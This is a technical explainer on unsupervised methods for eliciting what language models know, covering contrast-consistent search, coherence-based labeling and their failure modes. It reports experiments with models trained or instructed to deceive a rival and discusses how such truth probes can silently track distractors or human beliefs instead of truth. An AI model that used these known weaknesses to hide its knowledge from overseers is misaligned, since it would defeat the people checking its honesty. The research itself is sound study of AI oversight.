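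The original 2022 tests used six models, including T5 and RoBERTa, and ten datasets on subjects such as sentiment, topic and common sense. Most datasets supplied 1,000 questions, 600 of them for training. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. CCS was 71.2% accurate, about four percentage points better than asking the models directly, but a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less across phrasings of the same question, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for direct questioning.

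In another test, the prompt opened with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, since Burns and colleagues found that correct answers in the same place had a similar effect. The result therefore doesn't clearly show that the model encoded correct answers while giving wrong ones.

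Probes trained on one dataset also worked on others. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other tasks, so it had not just learned a quirk of the reviews. This is good evidence that many tasks share a direction, but it is no evidence that the direction represents truth rather than human belief, because people knew the answers to all of these questions.

### What each step assumes

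The consistency term uses negation as a second view of the proof. Both $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$ estimate the probability that the proof is valid, and the term rewards agreement between them, much as co-training does. But these views are far from independent given the label, because the same model reads the same proof both times and will probably miss the same gap.

The term does rule out some properties. A probe that detected number theory would give a high probability to both statements about a number theory proof. If both probabilities were 0.9, the loss would be 1.45.

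Like entropy minimization, the confidence term assumes that the boundary between true and false runs through a sparse region. Both can be reduced without finding such a boundary, by making the probabilities change abruptly. Suppose a direction gives the two members of a pair scores of 0.2 and −0.2, so that the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45 and the loss is 0.20. Multiplying all the weights by ten cuts the loss to 0.014 without changing any classification. Directions along which the activations are already widely spread need less scaling, so training tends to reach them sooner.

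Subtracting the averages in step 2 assumes balanced labels, as it did for the principal-component probe. If every proof in the collection were flawed, this step would remove the entire truth signal. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) argues that a method whose success depends on balanced labels isn't truly unsupervised, since someone has to know the labels to balance them. The damage varies in practice. For example, Canavan and colleagues found that probes trained only on incorrect math solutions still did well.

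### Any yes-or-no property fits

Even if all these assumptions hold, the loss doesn't single out truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions has a probe with the lowest possible loss. Take any property $h$, such as whether a proof contains an even number of words, and let $h=1$ if it does and $h=0$ if it doesn't. Now set

$$p(x^+)=h,\qquad p(x^-)=1-h.$$

The consistency term is $[h-(1-(1-h))]^2=0$. One of $h$ and $1-h$ is always zero, so the confidence term is zero too, and the probe would have a loss of zero. The average in step 5 is $h$, so this probe would sort the proofs by whether their word count is even.

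A second theorem starts from any probe, however it was trained. Choose any set of proofs whose verdicts you want to reverse, and replace $p$ with $1-p$ for both members of those pairs. The sum $p(x^+)+p(x^-)-1$ changes sign, so its square stays the same. The confidence term needs a small repair first, because the original version looks only for probabilities near zero. As a result, a probe that always answers 0.4 has a loss of 0.20, lower than the 0.25 for one that always answers 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version,

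$$\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-),\,1-p(x^+),\,1-p(x^-)\}^2,$$

which the replacement doesn't change. So the new probe has the same loss as the old one.

The relabeling argument applies here too. For every possible labeling of the 10,000 proofs, some probe has the same loss as the trained one, because the loss links each statement only to its negation, not to statements in other pairs.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that although these probes exist in principle, training might not find them, and a linear probe might not be able to represent them. Requiring the probe to be linear rules out more labelings as the number of pairs grows. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, and barring coincidences in the activations, a linear probe with 4,096 weights can push the loss toward zero for any labeling that uses both labels. With 10,000 pairs, it can no longer do this for most arbitrary labelings. It can still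 fit any property that the model represents linearly and that flips when "valid" becomes "flawed," so it might learn one of these properties instead of truth.

### What decides which property the probe finds

The simpler probe described earlier, the first principal component of the differences $x^+-x^-$, is nearly as accurate as CCS. In tests by Burns and colleagues, it averaged 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with pointing out in 2023 that most of CCS's performance therefore comes from the contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning, and that the consistency loss may matter little. In their own experiments, the two methods also agreed more often than their accuracies alone would explain.

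The similarity is less surprising after some algebra. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, write the scores of the two members along some direction as $a$ and $b$, each with an average of zero after step 2. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b)=E[a^2]+E[b^2]-2E[ab].$$

The squares are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term is large when the scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Taking the principal component therefore selects for much the same properties as CCS, without explicitly using logic.

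Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on each term of the CCS loss separately, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and five datasets on which CCS worked well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone, and between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. The consistency term can be small because the activations barely vary in some direction, which makes every probability close to 0.5. The confidence term pushes the probe toward directions of high variance, and truth is often one of these directions in contrast pairs.

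Truth is often the first principal component, but not always, and Schouten and Bloem's results limit Emmons's conclusion. When they read the activations at the period after the answer instead of at the answer, the first principal component scored between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS scored between 92% and 98%. On these datasets, truth was the second or fourth principal component.

Suppose, for example, that along one direction both scores have a variance of 10 and are unrelated to each other, so their difference has a variance of 20. Along the truth direction, the scores have a variance of 4 but are exact opposites, so their difference has a variance of 4 + 4 + 8 = 16. The principal component method therefore picks the unrelated direction. Schouten and Bloem's alternative drops the squared terms and keeps only $-2E[ab]$, which is 0 for the unrelated direction and 8 for truth. It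 matched CCS on the three datasets, and unlike CCS it doesn't depend on a random starting point. The exact formula for the CCS loss seems less important, since Fry et al. (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, obtained very similar probe weights from a different loss.

Schouten and Bloem's method also ranks all the directions, which gives the group something to inspect without labels. On Amazon reviews, one direction was much stronger than the rest. On COPA, a dataset about choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, two directions were strong and CCS did little better than chance. The top direction tracked whether the chosen option was pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the right answer 70% of the time. Several strong directions therefore suggest that the pairs differ in more than truth. A single strong direction is less informative,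 because it could just as well track what referees would accept as what is true.

### Distracting words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether an irrelevant property could displace the one they wanted probes to detect. They built pairs from movie reviews, with one member ending in "positive" and the other in "negative," and appended either "Banana" or "Shed," chosen at random, to both members of each pair. They trained 50 probes of each kind on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Without the extra words, the label-free methods classified the reviews well. When the words were added, accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%. The principal component separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

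This result is puzzling because both members of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected "Banana" would give them the same probability and have a high consistency loss. Laurito and colleagues' explanation is that a model may represent combinations of features along separate directions. One such combination is true when the answer is "positive" and the last word is "Banana," or when neither holds. Going from "negative" to "positive" moves the activations one way along the direction for this combination in a "Banana" pair, and the opposite way in a "Shed" pair. Each pair then looks like a statement and its negation, so the probe can get a low loss by sorting pairs by their last word.

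The character Alice may have the same effect. The label-free methods picked up her randomly chosen opinions instead of sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may only detect whether the final "positive" or "negative" matches the one earlier in the prompt, rather than represent her beliefs. The effect also varied by model. One statement of Alice's opinion was enough for Chinchilla and the original T5, but a version of T5 trained to follow instructions needed about five. Laurito and colleagues found a weaker effect in Mistral 7B. Adding Alice's opinion cut the accuracy of CCS to 56%, but few of the probes learned her opinion instead.

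A subtler experiment by Farquhar and colleagues comes closer to their main worry, that a probe might report what some person would say. Their prompts described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong topic for any text about a company, then asked about new texts without stating her answer. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers for companies while staying accurate on other topics. The principal component mostly stayed accurate on both kinds of text. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the CCS result on three other models. So there is solid evidence that explicit cues can mislead these probes, but much less evidence that the probes pick up an opinion the model has to infer.

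The wording of the prompt affects the accuracy of CCS even without a distractor. In experiments by Laurito and colleagues on a set of tricky true-or-false claims, telling the model to act as a professor, interpret each claim literally and avoid common myths raised CCS's accuracy from 66% to 76%. A probe trained on correct labels scored 81% with or without these instructions. Apparently, the activations contained about as much information about truth in both cases, and the instructions made it easier for an unsupervised method to find.

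### Whether more structure can single out truth

One reply is that very few properties in a real model behave like truth, so the group could list the candidates and choose among them. If that is right, the group would need only a few labels to choose. Suppose there are ten candidates, one is exactly right, and each of the others is wrong on at least 20% of the proofs. Then 31 randomly chosen expert reports would eliminate all the wrong ones with 99% probability. With 1,000 candidates, 52 reports would be enough.

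Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list is short. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these could behave like truth. They also cite *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), which constructed several probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy. The evidence since then is mixed, with one clear candidate on Amazon reviews and at least two on COPA. Nobody has made such a list for a task that people can't check. A candidate that agrees with truth on 99% of the proofs would also take far more reports to eliminate.

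Burns and colleagues suggested adding more consistency constraints. Rules for "and" and "or" could distinguish a probe from its exact reversal, but they don't reduce the number of possible labelings. The group could still mark the 10,000 proofs valid or flawed any way it liked, and work out the truth of every compound statement from those marks without contradiction.

Constraints between proofs would exclude more. If two proofs reach contradictory conclusions, for example, at most one of them is valid. A labeling based on word counts would soon break this rule. But a coherent reader with mistaken beliefs would satisfy it, and Farquhar and colleagues expect the beliefs of simulated people to pass such tests in general. Canavan and colleagues left more sophisticated constraints untested on these probes. (Later work applies a related idea to labels instead of activations.)

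### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distractors before training the probe. They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel out the difference between true and false but keep what the two share, such as "Banana." They cluster the pairs by these averages, then carry out step 2 within each cluster, where they also rescale the activations to have equal spread.

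Suppose that in the pair differences, truth contributes +1 or −1 along one direction, while the extra word contributes +3 for "Banana" and −3 for "Shed" along another. Both averages are zero over the whole dataset, so ordinary centering changes nothing, and the word's variance of 9 remains much larger than truth's variance of 1. But within the "Banana" cluster, the word always contributes +3, so subtracting the cluster's average removes it and leaves truth as the largest remaining difference.

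The table shows how often each probe identified the true sentiment of a review in the experiments on Mistral 7B.

| Distractor | CCS | CCS with cluster normalization | Principal component | Principal component with cluster normalization | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

For random words, cluster normalization improved both methods a lot, though both remained well below the supervised probe. For Alice's opinion, only CCS benefited much. Cluster normalization barely changed the results with the professor prompt, and Laurito and colleagues say it can't separate a model's own knowledge from that of someone it simulates. Canavan and colleagues also tried it on some of their harder datasets, and it didn't change their conclusions.

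A further problem with proofs is that the method needs labels to be balanced within every cluster, not just overall. Suppose truth contributes +1 for a valid proof and −1 for a flawed one. If 80% of the proofs in a cluster of polished proofs are valid, the average contribution there is 0.6. Subtracting it leaves the valid proofs at 0.4 and the flawed ones at −1.6, so a little noise is enough to push valid proofs across the boundary. If the clusters matched validity exactly, the method would remove the truth signal entirely. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the pair averages contain no information about truth. This is plausible for movie reviews with random words, but a flawed proof may well be longer or vaguer than a valid one, whichever word follows it.

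### When the context calls for a false answer

Because labels help so much in choosing between candidates, the group might train its probe on correct labels from situations where it trusts the model to answer honestly. Jayabahu shows how this can go wrong in the game where a model should tell an ally the secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. Each trial can be labeled with either the true bit or the answer the game calls for.

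| Listener | True bit | Answer called for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

In the ally trials the two columns are identical, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, so training a truth probe on those trials gives the same probe as training a called-for-answer probe. Ten thousand more ally trials wouldn't change this, however accurate the labels, because each new label would be the same in both columns. The relabeling argument also applies, because reversing every label in the rival trials doesn't change the training data.

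The same fact determines how the probe's scores relate on rival trials. Suppose four rival trials have true bits 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the probe scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9. There are four ways to pair a trial whose bit is 1 with one whose bit is 0, and the probe ranks the 1 higher in only one of them, so its AUROC for truth is 0.25. For the called-for answer the labels are reversed and so is every comparison, which gives 0.75. In general,

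$$\text{AUROC for the called-for answer}=1-\text{AUROC for truth}.$$

Jayabahu calls this the complementary-label identity. It follows from the labels alone and is not a finding about the model, but it changes how we should interpret a low score. The ally-trained probe scored 0.006 on a Gemma 2 model that always deceived rivals. By the identity, the same probe scored 0.994 as a detector of the called-for answer, so its low score is no evidence that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

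Aliasing doesn't determine whether a probe will track the truth on rival trials. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on those trials. The group couldn't have predicted any of these scores from ally trials.

Adding labeled rival trials to the training data resolves the ambiguity between these two labels, and the resulting probes scored 1.000 on all these models. They were not the ally-trained probes with the sign reversed. Truth matches the called-for answer for one listener and opposes it for the other, so a probe that is correct for both listeners can't be using a linear combination of the called-for answer and the listener's identity.

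In the main experiments, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu also tested a version in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In a Gemma model trained with rewards to deceive rivals, the probe could read the stated bit by layer 4. In one that was only instructed to deceive them, the probe's accuracy on the inferred bit stayed at chance through layer 16 and became perfect only in later layers, as we would expect if the probe were reading the result of a computation. But this doesn't show that the model uses the bit. In the Gemma model that always deceived rivals, adding the probe's direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

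For the group, the rival trials correspond to any situation where the context calls for a false verdict. It could create some cheaply by taking short proofs that experts have already checked and instructing the model to give the wrong verdict on them. Labels from these trials would separate truth from the called-for answer, but not from human belief, since the experts' beliefs about short proofs are correct. (Whether probes trained on easy cases work on hard ones is a separate question.)

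Jayabahu's results suggest that such a probe may transfer poorly to a new task. In one Gemma model, directions learned from stated bits with both listeners scored as low as 0.282 when applied without retraining to bits the model had to infer. New probes trained on the inferred bits reached 1.000 by layer 24, but training them required correct labels for the new task.

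## Self-consistent labels and tests with features more salient than truth

Contrast-consistent search connects each statement only to its own negation, so its loss does not depend on what one proof's label implies about another's. Internal Coherence Maximization, the method that Wen and colleagues used on the blog posts, relies mainly on connections between cases. It searches for a set of labels that a pretrained language model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on those labels.

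### Searching for labels that predict one another

To score a set of labels, the method leaves out one label at a time. The model reads all the other cases with their labels in its prompt and assigns a probability to the missing one. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the set's mutual predictability. A penalty, $I(D)$, counts labels that contradict each other, for example when two solutions with different answers to the same math problem are both labeled correct. The score of a labeled set $D$ is

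$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{ all other labeled cases})-I(D).$$

Here $x_i$ is the text of case $i$, because the method doesn't use activations, and α sets the weight of mutual predictability.

Suppose proofs A and B reach contradictory conclusions, so at most one is valid. Proofs C and D are on other topics. The probabilities in this table are invented, and α is 50, the value Wen and colleagues started with.

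| Labels for A, B, C, D | Probability of each label given the others | Mutual predictability | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid, flawed, valid, flawed | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | −0.66 | 0 | −33 |
| flawed, valid, valid, flawed | 0.3, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 | −3.43 | 0 | −171 |
| valid, valid, valid, valid | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −12 |

Calling everything valid gets the best score, because a model that has just read three valid proofs expects a fourth. The contradiction between A and B costs only 2 points (the formula counts the pair in both orders), which is too little to matter. Wen and colleagues also found that maximizing the score left many contradictions, so their search repairs contradictions directly:

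1. Give random labels to a few cases, usually eight.
2. Pick a case, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model considers most probable given the current labels.
3. If this contradicts another label, try every permitted combination for the two cases and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, keep the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and gradually falls.
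5. Repeat until the cases have labels, which took two to four steps per case on average.

With the paper's settings, the search accepts a 5-point drop 61% of the time at first, but only 2% after a thousand steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape poor labelings. Starting with a few random labels also matters, because the model did little better than chance with no labeled examples, and the search often got stuck when every case started with a random label.

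The prompt can hold only a limited number of cases. For larger collections, Wen and colleagues split the cases into several parts, fine-tune the model on the labels of all but one part, and use it to relabel the part they left out.

### Comparisons with human and correct labels

Wen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 models trained only to predict text. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for checking solutions to grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, and the Alpaca task is to judge which of two replies to a user is more helpful and harmless. These three tasks each had between 2,000 and 2,600 training cases. The table shows test accuracy for models given each kind of label, and for contrast-consistent search.

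| Task | Internal Coherence Maximization | Correct labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Blog author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not reported |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 65.2% | 53.0% |

On Alpaca, each training label came from one annotator, and each test label was the majority vote of four. The method therefore did better there than ordinary human supervision, but not necessarily better than supervision with correct labels.

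Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train a chat assistant. A pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet model labeled 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used its rewards to train the assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at math and coding. Another Claude reward model did the scoring, so this comparison is less direct than the ones in the table.

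One test of whether the models simply tolerated noisy labels compared the method's labels with randomly altered ones of the same accuracy. The method's labels gave substantially better results. Its mistakes therefore seem to follow a pattern natural to the model, which would make the labels easy to learn from but could also make the mistakes hard to notice.

The method failed most clearly in a test they designed, where the better of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, since the model's idea of a good poem doesn't favor poems that mention the sun. They conclude that the method can elicit only concepts already salient to the model. On Alpaca, it also needed the ban on contradictions, without which it almost always ended up giving every case the same label.

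### Clusters defined by the model

Mutual predictability works much like a cluster assumption in which the model's predictions determine which cases are alike. Suppose the model gives a label a probability of 90% if the most similar proofs have that label, and 10% if they have the other. A label that matches its neighbors adds −0.11 to the sum of log probabilities, and one that doesn't adds −2.30. The highest-scoring labelings therefore give similar proofs the same label, as a majority vote within each cluster would.

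Rigollet's clusters, however, come from the density of the unlabeled inputs, so more inputs locate them more precisely. The similarities here come mostly from pretraining, so another 10,000 unlabeled proofs might not improve them. The similarities also depend on the question in the prompt and on the labels already assigned, while Rigollet's clusters are fixed before anyone assigns a label.

The words used as labels also give a hint about the sign. A pretrained model already associates "true" with some statements more than others, so reversing every label usually makes the set less probable. This hint may weaken as the prompt includes more examples, because a model can also learn a reversed rule from them.

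Rigollet's error bound falls exponentially because experts label a random sample of each cluster. The most important difference in Internal Coherence Maximization is that nobody supplies correct labels for the vote. The votes come from the model's own labels, so the bound doesn't apply.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, provide a different guarantee. They define the coherence of a labeling as the log probability of all its labels together, which is closely related to mutual predictability. The negative of this number is the number of bits needed to describe the labeling using the model. Suppose the true labeling takes $L$ bits, and a learner chooses the labeling that best balances a short description against agreement with $N$ correct labels. With probability $1-\delta$, its accuracy is at least

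$$1-\sqrt{\frac{4L+2\log_2 e+2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

A better pretrained model improves the guarantee by making $L$ smaller. But suppose the model gives each of the 10,000 true labels a probability of 90% given the ones before it. Then $L$ is about 1,520 bits, and with δ = 0.05 the bound stays below zero until the group has about 6,100 correct labels. Without any labels, it gives no guarantee. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with a heuristic argument, that pretraining already provides the equivalent of labels.

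They also consider the objection that a labeling can be coherent but false, like a conspiracy theory. They answer that most such labelings contradict what the model learned in pretraining and so have low coherence, although they leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. This answer is weakest for common misconceptions, which agree with much of what people have written.

Opinion surveys show that many different viewpoints can be coherent. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used Internal Coherence Maximization to predict how particular groups, such as Republicans or people in Turkey, would answer survey questions. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, its labels were about as useful as the real survey answers, giving 81.9% accuracy against 81.0% for American political groups and 71.7% against 71.2% for 13 countries. The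 method did what was asked, since the prompt named the group, but the result supports the concern of Farquhar and colleagues that a model's representations of many people's beliefs can pass consistency tests. The group with the proofs therefore can't be sure that a prompt asking for validity will select validity rather than what mathematicians would accept.

### Simpler methods and larger training sets

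Much of the method's success doesn't depend on its elaborate search. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested its components separately on the same datasets. Even prompting with randomly labeled examples closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones. Such examples show the model what the task is and how to answer, though they can't teach it which answers are right.

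Their best simple method has three steps:

1. Ask the model to label some cases with no examples.
2. Correct any contradictions by keeping the label the model is most confident in.
3. Use these labels as examples in the next prompt, and repeat.

This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on such labels instead recovered 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels. For example, if the untrained model scored 50% and correct labels raised this to 80%, recovering 91% of the gap would mean scoring 77.3%.

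These results held for about 2,000 training cases. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points, but the label-free methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. For some, accuracy collapsed to between 50% and 55% within two passes through the data. Generating the labels once and keeping them fixed prevented the collapse, but accuracy was no better than with the small training set.

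Shrivastava and colleagues explain that larger fine-tuning runs probably teach the model something new instead of only eliciting what it can already do. Unlike pseudolabels, 30,000 correct labels add outside information about truth. They didn't run Internal Coherence Maximization itself on the larger sets. It might do better, but its labels come from the same kind of source as the pseudolabels.

They also found problems with the original comparison. On TruthfulQA, the rule about contradictions grouped the answers to each question by whether they were correct. For example, the dataset lists London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as wrong answers to a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. The rule forces all four to have the same label, so a model that labels one correctly also labels the other three correctly. The 90.9% in the table may therefore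 be too high. The original prompts also ended with a stray space, which may have lowered the accuracy of the untrained models and made the method's improvement look larger.

When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the method had labeled all 256 cases. Other researchers told them about similar problems. The search is also slow because the model must predict every existing label again at each step. Labeling 256 cases with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours, while their simple method labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

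Shrivastava and colleagues also trained a probe with an objective based on mutual predictability, and it performed about as well as contrast-consistent search. They point out that for a probe, mutual predictability is another way of seeking a wide margin. The objective is therefore related to the low-density assumption and should have the same weakness when the widest margin separates the data by something other than truth.

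### When another feature is more salient

The datasets in these experiments were favorable because their labels were roughly balanced, truth was among the most salient features, and every question had an answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each lacked one of these properties. The methods could train on unlabeled cases from the hard task, labeled cases from the easy task of comparing numbers, or both. The researchers used the true labels of the hard cases to evaluate the methods, to choose which layer the probes read and which sign the unsupervised probes had, and to train a few models as upper limits. A group without those labels would have to choose the layer and sign some other way.

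They didn't test Internal Coherence Maximization itself. Its closest stand-in was a bootstrapped prompting method like the one above, without the correction of contradictions.

In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B was given two solutions to each math problem, one right and one wrong, and asked which was better. In one version, the prompt attributed a randomly chosen solution to a professor. In the others, a randomly chosen solution had extra punctuation or was written in a different tense.

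| Added feature | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's agreement | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's agreement is more salient to the model than the tense. The amount of irrelevant variation in the text doesn't explain this pattern, since changing the tense can affect every sentence of a solution, while the professor's opinion takes up one line. For the proofs, a famous author or a confident claim that "experts have checked this" could have a similar effect.

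The methods had even more trouble with naturally occurring features. The LIAR dataset contains political statements whose accuracy is unrelated to whether they lean left or right. Every method's predictions mostly matched political leaning when the prompt was about political leaning. Even when the prompt was about factual correctness, the predictions of every method except ensembles of principal components matched political leaning more closely than factual correctness.

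In a dataset of online comments, the methods had to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit, but toxicity was more salient. Every label-free or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the labels for sexually explicit content. A different method avoided this problem on LIAR, so a group without labels would have no good reason to choose either one.

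In these failures, the assumption that the most prominent division in the data matches the label did not hold. The methods found a clear division in each dataset, but it was the wrong one. Without labels, they could only use the wording of the question to identify the right division, and that usually wasn't enough.

### Unbalanced training sets

Another set of tests violated the assumption of balanced labels. When Canavan and colleagues trained probes only on wrong math solutions, contrast-consistent search and the principal-component method did about as well as on balanced data, or better, even though subtracting the averages should remove the truth signal in that case. Training only on correct solutions made both methods considerably worse, as expected.

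They call the success on wrong solutions surprising. One possible explanation, which they didn't test, is that some errors are more obvious to the model than others. If an obvious error contributes −2 along the truth direction and a subtle one −0.5, the two still differ by 1.5 after subtracting the average, and a probe could find the direction from that difference. Correct solutions may vary less in this way. The test was also lenient because it measured only whether a probe ranked correct solutions above wrong ones, so the threshold, which unbalanced labels tend to shift, didn't matter.

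A more realistic test was less encouraging. Each case was a sequence of ten computer commands, either safe or part of an attempt to run malware, and the training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. When at least 99% of the training cases were safe, no method based on the unlabeled cases scored above 0.75 AUROC. The share of safe cases can't affect a probe trained only on number comparisons, which reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

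The commands had problems besides imbalance. In a later summary of the experiments, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores were already low on the balanced set because of salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences were about equally long, so a method that sorted them by length would have learned almost nothing about safety.

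### Questions with no factual answer

All these methods also assume that every case has one of two labels. To test this assumption, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as claims about what gun laws should be. A good method would score correct solutions high, wrong ones low, and opinions in between.

They measured this by how much of the spread in scores came from the math solutions. If $G$ stands for the scores on math and $P$ for the scores on politics, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, the measure is

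$$\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

Suppose the math scores have a variance of 4 and the math and political scores have equal averages. If the political scores have a variance of 0.25, the measure is 94%, as the group would want. If their variance is also 4, the measure is 50%, so the method is as confident about opinions as about arithmetic. If both variances stay at 4 but the averages differ by 4, the measure drops to 25%.

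Every label-free or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that ranked the math solutions well (AUROC above 0.8). According to the later summary, this happened because some label-free methods had learned to separate math from politics, while others treated opinions as ordinary factual claims. Bootstrapped prompting marked all the politically liberal answers correct.

This overconfidence follows from what the methods optimize. The confidence term in contrast-consistent search favors a definite verdict on every pair, and mutual predictability is highest when the model is sure of every label. A collection of hard proofs might include some that are too vague to count as valid or flawed, and others that the model cannot judge. These methods would probably give confident verdicts on many of those proofs.

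Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with political opinions is artificial. The mix probably made the two subjects easier for methods to separate. They could have avoided this by using opinions and factual claims about the same political topics.

### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to combine up to 256 probes, either random ones or the leading principal components, hoping that some would track truth even if the most salient one didn't. In the version without labels, they added the probes one by one and reversed any that disagreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the cases. This stops the probes from canceling out, but it doesn't favor those that track truth. If most of the probes respond to the professor, their shared response will dominate the total.

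The other remedy adds labels from the easy task. One version trains a single probe on both the loss from contrast-consistent search and the errors on easy cases. Another weights each probe in an ensemble by how well it ranks the easy cases. With this weighting, a probe that scores 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one that scores 0.6.

A probe that responds only to the professor should do no better than chance at ranking number comparisons, so it would get little weight. But a probe that tracks what people believe should rank them as well as one that tracks truth, because people rarely disagree about which number is larger. The easy labels can therefore remove some distractors, but not people's beliefs, the distractor that matters most for superhuman tasks.

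Both remedies helped sometimes, but not reliably. Ensembles of principal components avoided following political leaning on LIAR but failed on the online comments. Rescaling the probes so that each had the same influence lowered accuracy when the professor was present. The experiments tested only prompts and linear probes, so fine-tuning with these remedies might work better.

A few correct labels from the hard task may be more useful. Mahbub and colleagues asked for the real survey answer only where the model was least able to predict a label from the others. For Nigerian opinions, four such answers raised accuracy by 33 points to 70%, while four randomly chosen answers gave 42%. The result is encouraging, but they tested the method on only three countries, and the gain for Indonesia was modest. The method could also be a poor way to choose proofs for expert review. If the model shares a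 common misconception, the resulting wrong labels may be easy to predict, so the experts would review other proofs instead.

### Failures that nobody would notice

Without true labels to reveal these failures, a group would see only confident, consistent verdicts. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways humans would miss. If the method had learned the wrong feature, people might not find out until it caused serious harm.

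Silent failure also makes it hard to know when to stop training. Qiu and colleagues had a small Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 math problems, using its other answers as examples. Accuracy rose from 25% to an average peak of 46%, but had fallen to 36% after 40 rounds. Some of this drop is luck, because the peak is the best of many noisy measurements. Still, only someone with the correct answers could have stopped each run at its peak. The same is true of the Alpaca run that fell from 75% to 46%.

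Newer methods have this problem too. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) samples several solutions from a model and treats the most frequent answer as correct. It then shows a solution with that answer to a frozen copy of the model and trains the model to match the copy's word-by-word predictions. When the most frequent answer is wrong, the training reinforces the mistake, and agreement among the samples doesn't reveal it.

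The group can detect some of these failures without any correct labels by adding a random feature. It could attach a fictitious expert's verdict to each of 1,000 proofs, choosing "valid" or "flawed" by coin flip. If a method ignored the expert, its labels would match these verdicts about 50% of the time, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If they matched 60% of the time, the expert would clearly be influencing the labels. Passing the test would show only that this feature had little effect.

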